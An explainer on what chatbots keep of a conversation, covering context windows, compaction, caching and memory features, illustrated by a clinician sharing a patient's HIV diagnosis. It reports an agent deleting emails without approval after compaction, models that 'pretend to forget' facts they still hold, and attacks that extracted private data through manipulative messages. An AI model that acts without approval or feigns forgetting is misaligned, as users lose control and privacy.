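# What chatbots keep of a conversation, and whether sensitive details can reappear to the same user

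## What happens to a message typed into a chatbot?

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. People use them for homework and recipes, but also share things they would tell few other people, such as a debt, a diagnosis, or a client's or patient's file. Someone who has typed such a detail may later want to know where it went and whether the chatbot can bring it up again. The software around the model keeps a good deal of the conversation, although the model itself, which writes the replies, keeps nothing from one message to the next.

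For example, a clinician on a hospital ward might paste a patient note into a chatbot and ask for a handover summary. The note gives the patient's name, date of birth, and reason for admission, which is pneumonia. It lists her medicines and blood results, including a high potassium of 5.9, and mentions that she has HIV and has not told her family. In three further messages, the clinician asks whether any dose is wrong for her kidneys, what might explain the potassium, and whether the chatbot could draft a short letter to her daughter about going home. Whether the model still has the HIV diagnosis when it drafts the letter depends mostly on whether the whole conversation fits within the amount of text it can process at once.

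### The model and its context

A chatbot is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes what text should come next. Before the model processes text, software cuts it into small pieces called tokens. A newsletter explainer, *Context Windows Aren't Memory*, gives the rule of thumb that a token is roughly one word, or three to four characters. The number of tokens in a text varies between models because they cut text differently. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* mention that the same text comes to more tokens on Claude Haiku 5.5 than on its predecessor.

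A model's learning is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training ends before the public can use the model, and a conversation does not change the weights. In *Ethical/Safety Considerations*, the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine (SAEM) explains to clinicians that what a user enters does not become part of the model, and that the model has no access to it later unless a prompt supplies it again.

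A prompt is the text that an application sends to the model. The context is all the text the model works from when it writes one answer. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the provider, the company that runs the chatbot or the model behind it), the earlier messages on both sides, any attached files or stored memories, and the new message. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to a "working memory", as opposed to the text used in training. The comparison is fair if one adds that software assembles this memory afresh for every answer.

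A model can continue a conversation only if the earlier part is supplied again with each request. OpenAI tells developers that each request to its models is "independent and stateless", meaning that nothing carries over from the request before. Anthropic likewise tells developers in *Working with messages* to always send the full history. Both companies are describing their APIs, the interfaces through which other software sends requests to a model. In OpenAI's example, a knock-knock joke, the developer puts the earlier lines, both the user's and the model's, into one request, and the model supplies the next line.

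Developers can also let the provider retrieve the earlier messages. OpenAI can store them on its own servers, so the application sends only the new message and a reference to the last response. OpenAI then assembles the context, but the model still needs the same information. Every earlier token in the chain is still charged as input.

### The clinician's note, turn by turn

Suppose the standing instructions are 1,000 tokens long, the note is 600 and the request for a summary is 20. Each later question is 30 tokens and each answer is 300. These figures are invented but ordinary. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so the note would fill about a page and a half.

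| Turn | What the clinician adds | Tokens going into the model | Tokens once it has answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The note and a request for a handover summary (620) | 1,620 | 1,920 |
| 2 | A question about doses (30) | 1,950 | 2,250 |
| 3 | A question about the potassium (30) | 2,280 | 2,580 |
| 4 | A request for a letter to the daughter (30) | 2,610 | 2,910 |

The clinician has entered 710 tokens in all, but the model has processed 8,460 tokens of input because it received the full note four times. At turn 4, when the model is due to write the letter to the daughter, the context still contains the HIV diagnosis exactly as the clinician pasted it. The diagnosis probably appears twice, since a decent handover summary would also have mentioned it.

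The note stays until the conversation nears the limit of the context window, the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. As of December 2026, Anthropic's current models have a window of 1 million tokens, and some older ones have 200,000. In the Claude chat app, a few models have 500,000. Nearly everything counts toward the limit, including the system prompt, images, documents and the answer in progress.

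Each further exchange in the example adds 330 tokens. At that rate the conversation would overflow a 200,000-token window on turn 602 and a million-token window on turn 3,026, far more turns than anyone would type about one patient. Reasoning and attached files can fill the window much sooner. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and on its recent models Anthropic's API keeps the reasoning from earlier turns in the context by default. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning per turn, the smaller window overflows on turn 86. Files use up space even faster. At 400 tokens a page, a 500-page hospital chart fills a 200,000-token window by itself, and a patient with a long history may well have one. In practice, the note stays in the window throughout a short conversation, and when a long conversation loses it, uploads are generally the cause.

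### When a conversation outgrows the window

If the input is larger than the context window, Anthropic's API rejects the request with an error saying that the prompt is too long. That suits developers, who can shorten the text and try again, but a chat app has to make room without asking the user to shorten anything.

It can cut off the oldest text. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces such as claude.ai can manage the window on a "first in, first out" basis. The clinician's note was in the first message, so it would be removed first, and the model would then have no access to it.

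The chatbot's answers may repeat what the note contained, and because they are newer, they stay in the context longer. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a study of users' standing instructions in long sessions with AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. In one test, the researchers kept only the five most recent turns of coding sessions whose instructions had come at the start. This should have removed nearly all of the instructions, but 17.5% survived because the agent had restated them in some sessions as it worked. When the researchers inserted instructions into finished conversations, where nothing later referred to them, at most 0.4% survived. A diagnosis repeated in the handover summary would likewise stay in the context after the note was cut.

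Current products more often use compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) traces the steps in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the token count crosses a threshold, the software sends the model the entire history with a fixed instruction to summarise it. The summary then replaces the history in every later request. Most popular agents work this way.

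In May 2026, Anthropic's *Compaction* listed 150,000 tokens as the default threshold for its version of compaction and 50,000 as the minimum a developer could set. The clinician's conversation, without attachments or reasoning, would reach 150,000 tokens on turn 451. Attaching about 370 pages of old records to the fifth message would bring it to the threshold immediately. Anthropic has since added a variant in which the application decides when to compact, and its *Compaction overview* explains how a developer can keep the last few turns word for word and summarize only the earlier ones. In the Claude chat app, compaction is automatic on paid plans once the user has turned on code execution, which lets Claude run small programs.

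### What a summary keeps and what it loses

In May 2026 Anthropic's default instruction for summaries was to "write down anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", with no mention of confidentiality. Details are therefore kept if they help with the task, and for a clinician's task a diagnosis is among the most useful details in a note. The summary would probably keep "patient with HIV, admitted with pneumonia, potassium raised" and omit the date of birth. Developers can replace the default instruction, so a hospital's software team could tell the model to leave identifying details out of its summaries.

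Anthropic's API returns the summary as text, so the hospital's developers could read it to check for the diagnosis. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that the company says is not meant for people to interpret, so neither the clinician nor the developers could do the same.

No summariser can promise to keep everything that will matter. *KVMem* (2026) has a short argument for this. Write H for a conversation's history and C(H) for its compacted form. Since C(H) is much shorter than H, there must be two different histories with the same summary:

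C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂.

Two different conversation histories can produce the same summary. If the model has only that summary, it must respond identically to a later question in both cases, even when the correct answers differ. For example, a note with a potassium of 5.9 and another with 6.3 might both be summarised as "potassium raised". If the clinician later asks whether the value was above 6, the model cannot tell from the summary. A longer summary makes this problem rarer, but the only way to rule it out would be to know what the user will ask when writing the summary.

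Measured losses of information are large in practice. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists of drug facts, each stating how strongly one drug acts on one protein. As long as the list was in the context, the model answered every question correctly, even when 7,000 facts filled 97.5% of its context window. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as a context grows. The result is compatible with this warning because every fact in the experiment had a unique label, which made it far easier to find than a remark in the middle of a ward note.

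The researchers then had the model compress 2,000 of the facts, about 111,000 characters, into a 3,000-character summary. Working from the summary, it answered 40% of their questions correctly. For the other 60%, it said it did not have the information rather than inventing an answer. The 40% presumably depends on which facts the questions covered, because a summary of that length holding 40% of the list, or 800 facts, would have fewer than four characters for each. It is still believable that compression loses facts and that the model admitted when it lacked them.

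*LANTERN* (Subramani, 2026) comes closer to ordinary use because it draws on 94 real conversations between people and chatbots, each at least 20 turns long. The study extracted 1,894 specific facts from them, such as settings, decisions and names. A model then summarised the first half of each conversation, except for the last four messages before the midpoint. More than half of the specific facts were lost in this one round of summarising. Typically, the summaries lost precision. For example, a port number in a discussion about software became "configured the database". In the same way, "potassium 5.9, up from 4.8 on Tuesday" would become "discussed blood results".

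Compaction preserves instructions less well than facts. Wang and colleagues studied "side constraints", their term for conditions that a user attaches to a task and expects to keep applying. In one experiment, an agent had to suggest emails for deletion but delete nothing until the user approved. It followed this rule in all 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of them afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the rule. Across the wider set of tests, summaries kept an average of 17% of such constraints.

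Retention varied widely around that average. For one commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, it ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the kind of conversation. The test was also severe because the researchers gave each instruction only once, in the first message of a conversation of around 100,000 tokens, and built the chat examples by joining more than a hundred separate exchanges. In conversations of only 10,000 tokens, retention on one set of tasks rose to about 90%. Repeating an instruction, giving it late in the conversation, or marking it as important also helped.

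Summarizing a summary loses more detail. Zahn and Chana planted 20 project rules in an 88-turn conversation and compacted it repeatedly. After one round, 91% of the rules remained, falling to 62% after two and 46% after three. The model kept working with no sign that anything had changed. Codex displays a warning that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

Suppose the clinician's first message had included the words "do not mention the HIV in anything meant for the family". The diagnosis has a fair chance of surviving compaction because it bears on nearly every clinical question, but the instruction is the kind of side condition that summaries drop. This is an inference from separate findings, since none of these researchers tested a sensitive fact and an order to withhold it in the same compaction. It is consistent with the inbox experiment, in which the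 summary kept the task of deleting emails but lost the condition attached to it. Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a second, smaller model picks out the user's standing instructions as they arrive and appends them to every summary. This kept over 90% of the instructions.

Text that has left the context may still exist elsewhere. *You don't need long context* (2026) points out that an application can keep a full record of every message and let the model search it for details lost from the summary when a question calls for them. Anthropic's chat app similarly preserves the full chat history so that Claude can refer to it even after summarising the earlier part. Subramani built such an archive using ordinary search methods, and it retrieved 76.3% of the facts. The models made only partial use of them. Across four commercial models, correct answers to questions about the facts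 rose from 36.3% to 44.7%. A clinician who assumes that a long conversation has pushed the note out of reach may therefore be wrong, depending on the product.

### Caches and other short-lived copies

Providers use caching to avoid much of the work of processing the whole conversation again for every message. As a model processes text, it computes intermediate results for each token, called key-value states, which it uses to refer back to earlier tokens. OpenAI explains that its prompt cache holds these states, not the tokens themselves. When the next request opens with exactly the same text, the model reuses the saved states and processes only what is new. At turn 2 of the clinician's conversation, 1,620 of the 1,950 tokens match the input from turn 1, so the model processes only the other 330, which are its first answer and the new question.

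In one sense, a trace of the note remains on the provider's machines between messages, as numbers computed from it. These cached states cannot bring the note back into a conversation, because they can be reused only when the identical text arrives again. If the clinician corrects a single word of the note, the match fails from that message onward, and a new conversation that does not contain the note has nothing to match. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* adds that the answer is the same with or without the cache.

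Cache entries also do not last long. Anthropic holds them only in memory, for five minutes by default, and each use restarts the clock. Developers can pay for an hour instead. After expiry Anthropic deletes the entries "promptly, though not immediately", and it never shares them between customer organisations. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and its *Prompt caching* page gives similar limits. The system usually clears a cache after five to ten idle minutes and always within an hour of its last use, although an extended option raises the limit to 24 hours. If the clinician steps away for fifteen minutes, the cache has probably expired before the next question. The application then sends the note again and the model processes it from the beginning, which the clinician notices only as a slight delay.

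Since November 2, 2026, Anthropic has also offered developers message threads, a trial feature that holds the conversation on the server so that each new request can be short. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. Anthropic's *API and data retention* specifies that the contents stay encrypted in memory, never go into permanent storage, and disappear within an hour of the last use. OpenAI's server-held conversations serve much the same purpose but can be kept much longer. OpenAI saves individual responses for 30 days by default, but that limit does not apply to responses attached to a stored conversation. A clinician using a hospital chatbot could be unable to tell from the screen whether the provider will discard a note within the hour or still have it the next month.

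### Where a typed detail can persist

Leaving these brief technical copies aside, something the clinician typed can persist in four places.

- The context feeds every later answer in the same conversation, for as long as the note, a summary of it or an answer that repeats it remains inside the window.
- Memory, a product feature that stores details from past conversations and adds them to the context of new ones, feeds later answers even in conversations where the clinician never pasted the note.
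- Provider records, the prompts and answers that the company stores on its own systems, feed no answer by themselves, and a detail in them returns only if some feature searches them and copies the passage into the context.
- Training data, the text from which a provider builds its later models, cannot affect the rest of the clinician's conversation, because training takes weeks and happens separately, but it can influence the answers of a future model if the provider includes the conversation in it.

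## Can a detail typed earlier in a conversation reappear in a later answer?

Yes, a detail typed at the start of a conversation stays in the model's context for later answers, unless the app has cut it or dropped it when summarising the conversation. It reappears most often because the user asks for it, but sometimes it turns up unasked in an answer where it does not belong. It can also affect the wording of an answer that never mentions it, which a reader has no way of noticing.

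Suppose the clinician finishes the letter to the daughter and stays in the same conversation. The next message contains the note of a second patient, a man who also came in with pneumonia. His potassium is 4.1, and his note contains nothing about HIV. The clinician asks for a handover summary and then for a letter to his family doctor. The model writes both with the woman's entire note still in the context.

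### When the user asks for it

If the clinician asks what the woman's potassium was and the chatbot answers "5.9", the detail has reappeared, as the clinician wanted. Current models do this well but not perfectly. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 50 synthetic conversations, averaging about 85,000 tokens, in which invented users mention facts such as a home address or an operation. With the full conversation in the context, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna answered 84.4% of questions about those facts correctly, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered 75.0% correctly.

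Chatbots recall a fact less reliably when a conversation contains several versions of it, as hospital records usually do. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, give the example of a blood pressure of 120 at triage, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge, where the current value is 125. They tested models on word lists rather than patient records, changing the value of each of 46 categories between 3 and 400 times and then asking for the latest values. Accuracy fell by a roughly equal amount each time the number of changes doubled, and most of the wrong answers were older values. Accuracy fell less in larger models.

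A ward patient has perhaps a dozen potassium results, so the clinician's case is at the easy end of that test, and the models tested date from 2025. The error can still cause problems in medicine, because an out-of-date result looks exactly like a current one when the answer omits its date.

### When it turns up uninvited

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, measured how often a chatbot's answer wrongly carries something over from an earlier answer. They had GPT-5.2 write new answers at 729 points in 150 chats from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked the new answers for this error and flagged 104 of them (14.3%), spread over 59 of the 150 chats.

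The most common fault was that the model kept using an earlier approach after the user had changed the request. In one of the study's examples, a user asked for code that plots data by one method and later asked for a different method. The new code kept a setting from the old code, which caused a bug. In another example, a user moved a story to a new location and the model confused the new location with the previous one.

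The 14.3% covers recycled code, invented facts and faulty formulas, so it doesn't measure how often private details surface. A model flagged the cases, and the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand. They counted only material from the chatbot's own earlier answers, not what the user had typed. That limit matters less in the clinician's case, because the first handover summary is one of those earlier answers and probably includes the HIV diagnosis.

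Older, cruder experiments tested whether unrelated earlier text makes answers worse. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, gave models six turns of one task and then a question from another, and compared their accuracy with that on the same question with no earlier turns. After six rounds of summarising news, accuracy on algebra questions fell by about 8% for GPT-4, 10% for GPT-3.5 and around 20% for two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. The margin of error for GPT-3.5 was larger than the drop. When the final question was whether a film review was positive, the earlier turns hardly affected accuracy. Some changes of task improved accuracy, and Mistral-7B did 12% better at algebra after a run of film reviews. The researchers found only a weak relationship between how different the two tasks were and how accuracy changed.

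*Does small talk with a medical provider affect ChatGPT's medical counsel?* tested the same generation of models by mixing casual conversation into medical exam cases. ChatGPT-3.5 became significantly less accurate, while ChatGPT-4 did not. Both studies are now dated, and stronger models were already less affected in 2024. The studies are evidence that irrelevant text can disturb an answer, which is a different problem from a diagnosis turning up in a letter where it doesn't belong.

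The topic of the earlier text also matters. In simulated conversations, *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that a model's internal state at one turn strongly influenced its state at the next when the topics were similar, and did so much less when the conversation jumped between topics. This does not contradict Gupta and colleagues, since a change of topic can make an answer worse without bringing the old topic into it. The finding suggests that details about one pneumonia patient are more likely to reappear in an answer about a second pneumonia patient than in an answer about holiday plans.

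### Two patients in one conversation

Nobody seems to have put two patients' notes into one chat and counted the details that cross from one to the other. The closest evidence comes from a small pilot in a study of skin lesions, *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude in clinical and dermoscopic image analysis*. Before the main comparison, the researchers showed each chatbot a series of lesions in a single conversation. After about 10 to 12 lesions in a row with the same diagnosis, Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to repeat that diagnosis for the next one. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did not consistently do this in runs of up to 12. The researchers then restarted the chat after every five lesions as a precaution. This is limited evidence, because the pilot was brief, newer models have since replaced those tested, and repeating a diagnosis is different from attaching a personal detail to the wrong person.

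Experiments on models that take spoken input come closer to that second error. In a dialogue from *The Right Source Is Not Enough* (2026), a woman's backpack is orange and her suitcase is purple. A model called MOSS correctly answered orange when asked about the backpack, but gave the same answer for the suitcase. Over 2,048 such pairs of questions, MOSS got both answers right in 76.51% and a second model, MiMo, in 93.31%. The equivalent mistake to fear on a ward is reporting one patient's potassium result as another's.

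Text models may well do better, as in Zahn and Chana's test with drug facts, but those facts had unique labels and ward notes do not. Both of the clinician's notes probably refer to "the patient", and so do the questions that follow. Using "patient A" and "patient B" in every message would plausibly reduce mix-ups, though this is untested, and these labels don't identify anyone.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some mixing. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* mathematically analyses attention, the component that lets a model draw on earlier tokens while it processes a new one. It concludes that attention naturally blends information from different tasks in one prompt, which can help or harm the later task.

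If a mix-up causes the letter to the man's doctor to list HIV among his conditions, his record will contain a false diagnosis, but the letter won't reveal that the woman has HIV. A letter that compares his recovery with that of "the previous patient, who has HIV" does disclose something about her, and a reader on the same ward might work out who she is.

Researchers who test chatbots on medical cases often avoid the problem by starting a new session for each case. *Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts*, a study of diagnosis in two tropical diseases, used 192 separate sessions for its 24 cases, four models and two prompts to rule out contamination between cases. The practice used to be rarer. *Large language model use in clinical oncology*, a review of earlier cancer studies, found that only 9 of 34 opened a new chat for each prompt. Studies that keep the history, such as *Large Language Model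 Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, do so because one patient's case unfolds over several questions and the model needs the earlier answers. Many accuracy figures therefore do not cover a clinician's use of one conversation for a whole ward round.

### Why "forget that" removes nothing

Suppose the clinician notices the risk and types "forget the HIV, it's confidential". The app adds this sentence to the end of the conversation and deletes nothing. The next request to the model therefore contains the woman's note, its summary, every other answer and one more mention of HIV. The request now includes an instruction about how to treat that text, but the model might not follow it.

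Xie and colleagues measured how often requests to forget something work. Their conversations contained 135 such requests, and each conversation had a twin in which small talk replaced the request. A request counted as successful only if the model replied that the information was unavailable, did not reveal it, and could still recall it in the twin. For requests to replace a fact, the model had to give the new value. With the full conversation in the context, GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded on 26.8% of the questions and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 53.6%.

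DeepSeek scored higher, but it also refused to answer questions about things the user had never asked it to forget. It got only 46.0% of those questions right, against 73.3% for GPT-5.6-Luna. In 66 of its 81 failures on these questions, it gave a blanket reply that it did not have the information. When the researchers tried indirect questions, role play and similar pressure, DeepSeek's success rate dropped to 32.9%. Across the chatbots and memory systems they tested, requests to forget a whole category, such as everything medical, were among the hardest.

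The conversations were synthetic, but other work supports the same conclusion. Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, tested models on 2,000 dialogues and found that they struggled when earlier text interfered, though they did well when there was nothing to ignore. Better memory did not make models better at forgetting. When Wang and Sun added notes to their word lists telling the models to forget or ignore the earlier values, accuracy improved only marginally.

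Withdrawing a fact can also make models wrongly change answers that didn't depend on it. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one version of the task, candidate B had both priority and the highest score. The researchers then withdrew B's priority, leaving the earlier conversation in place. B was still the right choice, but the models picked B only 46.7% of the time, although they had answered every question correctly before the withdrawal. When the withdrawal did change the right answer, they were correct 93.1% of the time.

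Letting the models write out brief reasoning first raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. Asking them to review the remaining evidence helped much less, adding about 3 percentage points on average across four sets of problems. These were small and medium-sized models, and the best current ones may do better. The equivalent on the ward would be a message such as "ignore the potassium, the sample was spoiled". The model might then also drop its advice to reduce a dose, even though the patient's kidney function alone justified that advice.

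*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) looked inside models trained to comply with requests to forget. Small models reached up to 95% accuracy at withholding the facts they were asked to forget. A model processes text in a series of layers, and in these models the correct answer formed in the middle layers and persisted until the last one, where the refusal replaced it. The researchers wrote that the models "pretend to forget". The study tested facts learned in training, not text typed by a user, but it shows that a model can convincingly refuse to give information it still holds.

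"Keep this confidential" is also an instruction, and compaction tends to drop instructions of this kind. While it remains in the context, it has some effect, and models generally refuse a plain request for information they have been told to protect. They are less reliable when someone deliberately tries to extract it. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) used automated attackers on 15 models and drew out privacy leaks in 86% of their health scenarios, though this result reflects determined attacks rather than ordinary use.

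### What editing a message or starting again does

To keep a detail out of an answer for certain, the clinician has to keep it out of the context. Chat apps commonly let a user edit an earlier message and continue from there. If the app rebuilds the conversation from the edited message, the actions open to the clinician have these effects:

| What the clinician does | What the next request contains | Is the diagnosis still in it? |
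|---|---|---|
| Types "forget the HIV" | The whole conversation and the new instruction | Yes, one more time than before |
| Edits the latest message | Everything before that message, and the edited version | Yes |
| Edits the first message to take the diagnosis out of the note | The edited note, without the answers that followed | No |
| Starts a new conversation | Whatever the clinician types there, and any stored memories | Only if a memory contains it |

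The second row is easy to get wrong because editing the request for the daughter's letter leaves the diagnosis in the note, the handover summary and perhaps the answer about doses, where HIV medicines would be relevant. Editing also changes only what the model receives from then on, and the provider may still have the earlier version in its records.

Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence that removing text works where instructions do not. They took the 96 answers with the three most common kinds of carryover, replaced all the earlier answers in those conversations with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer flagged any of the new answers, although in one of them GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier replies, calling them "unrelated garbage text".

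The drop from 96 to zero slightly overstates the effect. The model can hardly copy a setting from code that is no longer there, and because the researchers chose cases that had gone wrong, some would probably not have gone wrong on a second try anyway. The experiment does rule out the conversation's length as the explanation, because the filler was just as long.

People lose less by starting a new conversation than they might expect. In the same study, 36.4% of users' messages in the middle of real conversations needed nothing from earlier. Keeping only the latest exchange often gave answers as good as those written with the full history, although removing all the history made answers clearly worse overall. Nothing in the woman's note helps anyone write about the second patient, so a new conversation for him loses nothing and keeps her diagnosis out of the context, unless the product's memory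 feature brings it back.

### Traces in answers that never mention the detail

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) showed that a chatbot can leak a secret even when the usual check, looking for the secret in its answer, finds nothing. The researchers gave eight proprietary models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI a random number and told them never to reveal it. No model disclosed the number in 160 direct requests. The researchers then gave the models ordinary, unrelated tasks and trained separate programs to guess the number from the answers alone.

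For two-digit numbers, the guesses were always right with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit numbers, they were right 82% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with once in 10,000 tries by chance. For eight-digit numbers, the best result was 41% of individual digits correct, compared with 10% by chance, which is still far from recovering the whole number. With GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, guesses were no better than chance for numbers of four digits or more.

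The researchers think that a model told to protect a value avoids it, which leaves a pattern. Other numbers in the same context, which the model was not told to protect, stayed at chance. Among the eight models, those that avoided the number more also leaked it more (rank correlation 0.95), although this mostly reflects the gap between the models that leaked and the two that barely did.

The wording of the instruction had a large effect on some models. With Claude Opus 4.6, the guesses got about 5% of digits right under a one-line instruction, no better than chance, and 64% under a long, emphatic policy. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked strongly whatever the wording. So a firmer instruction to keep a secret can make it easier to guess, even if the model still refuses to state it.

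A further experiment replaced numbers with personal facts. The researchers took one user's profile from CIMemories, a published set of profiles and tasks, and gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections of 15 facts from it, such as health conditions and financial events. The model then carried out routine tasks, and a trained program guessed from the answers which facts had been in the context. The measure of success was its advantage over chance:

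advantage = share of present facts it flagged − share of absent facts it flagged

The program flagged 63.8% of the facts that were present and 31.9% of those that were absent, an advantage of 0.319. A language model that read the answers for explicit mentions flagged 8.2% and 2.4%, an advantage of 0.058. When the researchers adjusted the program so that it also flagged only 2.4% of absent facts, it caught 14.0% of the present ones.

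The answers therefore contained more information than their wording showed, but not enough to draw reliable conclusions about any one person. If one patient in a hundred had a certain condition, a program with the same error rates would wrongly flag about 32 of every hundred patients without it, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

There are other reasons these figures may not apply directly to the clinician's letters. The memory experiment covered one profile and one model. The results for numbers are the best the researchers obtained after choosing the most revealing tasks, and open-ended writing revealed almost nothing. Their programs had to be given the length of the number and had been trained using the same model. Nobody tested a secret in free text, such as a diagnosis in the middle of a ward note.

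Hidden traces also make little difference to someone reading their own answers, because the user already knows the detail. They matter when the answers go to other people, especially when an outsider can collect many of them, as with an assistant that replies to a person's email. In a test of such an assistant, Fairoze and colleagues used manipulative messages to recover full US Social Security numbers that direct requests had not produced. The daughter will receive only one letter, so she is far more likely to learn of the diagnosis from a sentence that mentions HIV than from a hidden trace. The clinician can catch such a sentence by reading the letter before it goes out.

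## How can a detail from one conversation turn up in another?

A detail from an old conversation can turn up in a new one if the chat app has stored it, or finds it by searching the old conversation, and then gives it to the model as text along with the new question. The user usually doesn't see that text.

Suppose that two weeks after writing to the daughter, the clinician starts a new conversation and types "Draft a reply to a patient's daughter who asks how her mother is getting over pneumonia". The clinician does not mention HIV or paste the note again, but the HIV diagnosis can still be in the context when the model writes the reply.

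### From the ward note to a new prompt

Memory works in four steps. Software goes through a conversation and picks out details that may be useful later, stores them as short pieces of text, selects some or all of them for a new conversation, and places them in the context with the user's question.

According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an account of how ChatGPT's memory feature has changed, the first version in April 2024 relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July" to pick out details. Since April 2025, a background process has also gone through past chats and collected details that nobody asked it to keep.

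Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a test of how models use memories, write the stored details as a set of statements, M = {m₁, m₂, …, mₙ}. The clinician's first conversation might produce three:

- m₁: The user works on a hospital ward and writes handover summaries.
- m₂: The user wants abnormal blood results listed first.
- m₃: The user is treating a woman with pneumonia and HIV whose family does not know about the HIV.

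In the simplest design, which many products use, the app joins all of M to the new question q to make the prompt p:

p = [M ‖ q]

The sign ‖ means one text follows the other. Here p consists of the three statements followed by the request for a reply to the daughter, so the model receives the HIV diagnosis as if the clinician had typed it a minute ago. The statements total perhaps 60 tokens, a tenth of the original note, so including them every time takes little computation.

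An app can instead select only the memories that seem relevant to the user's request. The memory containing the diagnosis is about a woman with pneumonia and her family, so it matches the clinician's request for a letter to the daughter better than the other two memories do. Selection would probably keep the diagnosis out of an answer about holiday plans but let it into the letter, where it could do the most harm.

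The wording of m₃ matters too. If memory software dropped the conditions a user sets as readily as compaction does, it might store "a woman with pneumonia and HIV" without the part about her family. The model would have this information with nothing to show that it was secret. Nobody seems to have tested this with patient notes.

ChatGPT does save health details in its memory. Zannettou (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. About 28% contained personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. KIberblick's *Studie* (2026), a German news report on the research, adds that 7% of entries held specially protected data such as health information, and that 35% of participants (28 of 80) had health details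 in memory.

The participants were regular users who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it, so the percentages may differ among all users. The entries also predate the memory system that OpenAI began to release in June 2026, which depends less on explicit requests. In the study, 84% of the entries were based directly on what the user had told ChatGPT. The other 16% were not, which calls for caution when one conversation has covered two patients. An entry that attributed the woman's diagnosis to the man would carry the mistake into later conversations.

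### Where remembered details come from

"Memory" covers several features, and a detail that the user has removed from one can still come back through another.

Saved memories are separate entries, like m₁ to m₃, that the user can usually read and delete one by one. The software may save them at the user's request or on its own. Gemini has a similar list called "Instructions for Gemini", or "Saved info" in some regions. Users can add to it in the settings or by asking Gemini to remember something, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

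An app can also refer to past chats directly. On paid plans, Claude can search old conversations when the user asks something like "what did we discuss about the pneumonia patient?" and copy the relevant passages into the context. This search can recover details that a short memory would leave out, such as the potassium of 5.9. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) reported in February that Gemini refers to earlier conversations without a reminder from the user.

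OpenAI's newer "improved memory" keeps a broad summary that software continually rewrites. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. By the same process, "is treating a woman with pneumonia and HIV" might become "treated a woman with pneumonia and HIV in November 2026". The updated memory would be accurate but would still include the diagnosis.

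In ChatGPT, chats in a project with project-only memory can draw on one another but not on chats outside the project, and outside chats cannot draw on them. Claude gives every project its own memory. If the clinician keeps all the ward's letters in one project, the diagnosis cannot turn up in a chat about holiday plans outside it, but it can still turn up in a letter about the next patient. A separate project for each patient would prevent that.

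Files and connected apps can supply details that no memory entry contains. Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT can use files in the user's Library, which stores uploads, and content from apps such as Gmail. Gemini can connect to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos and other Google services. If the clinician emailed the handover summary to a colleague from a connected account, the diagnosis could reappear from that email even after it was gone from the chats.

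Remembered details can affect web searches and spoken answers as well as written ones. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, explains that ChatGPT may use them to word a web search, for example by adding the user's location or diet to a query about restaurants. Android Authority reported that Gemini Live, Google's voice chat, now uses memories of past chats. A clinician who asks it a question aloud on the ward might hear an answer that refers to an earlier patient.

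### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini compared

The settings below are for personal accounts, as described in the three companies' most recent help pages and announcements as of December 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default? | Depends on plan and region | Memory: yes. Search of past chats: yes, on paid plans | Yes in Google's UK launch |
| Health details | Can enter memory if the user shares them | Not saved to memory unless the user opts in | May be used from past chats |
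| What the user can see | A summary or a list of saved memories, and sources under some answers | Every remembered topic in full, and links to past chats used in an answer | Saved instructions, past chats, and source labels under some answers |
| What the user can switch off | Memory, and in some accounts saved memories and past chats separately | Memory, search of past chats, and sensitive topics | Memory, saved instructions, and each connected app |
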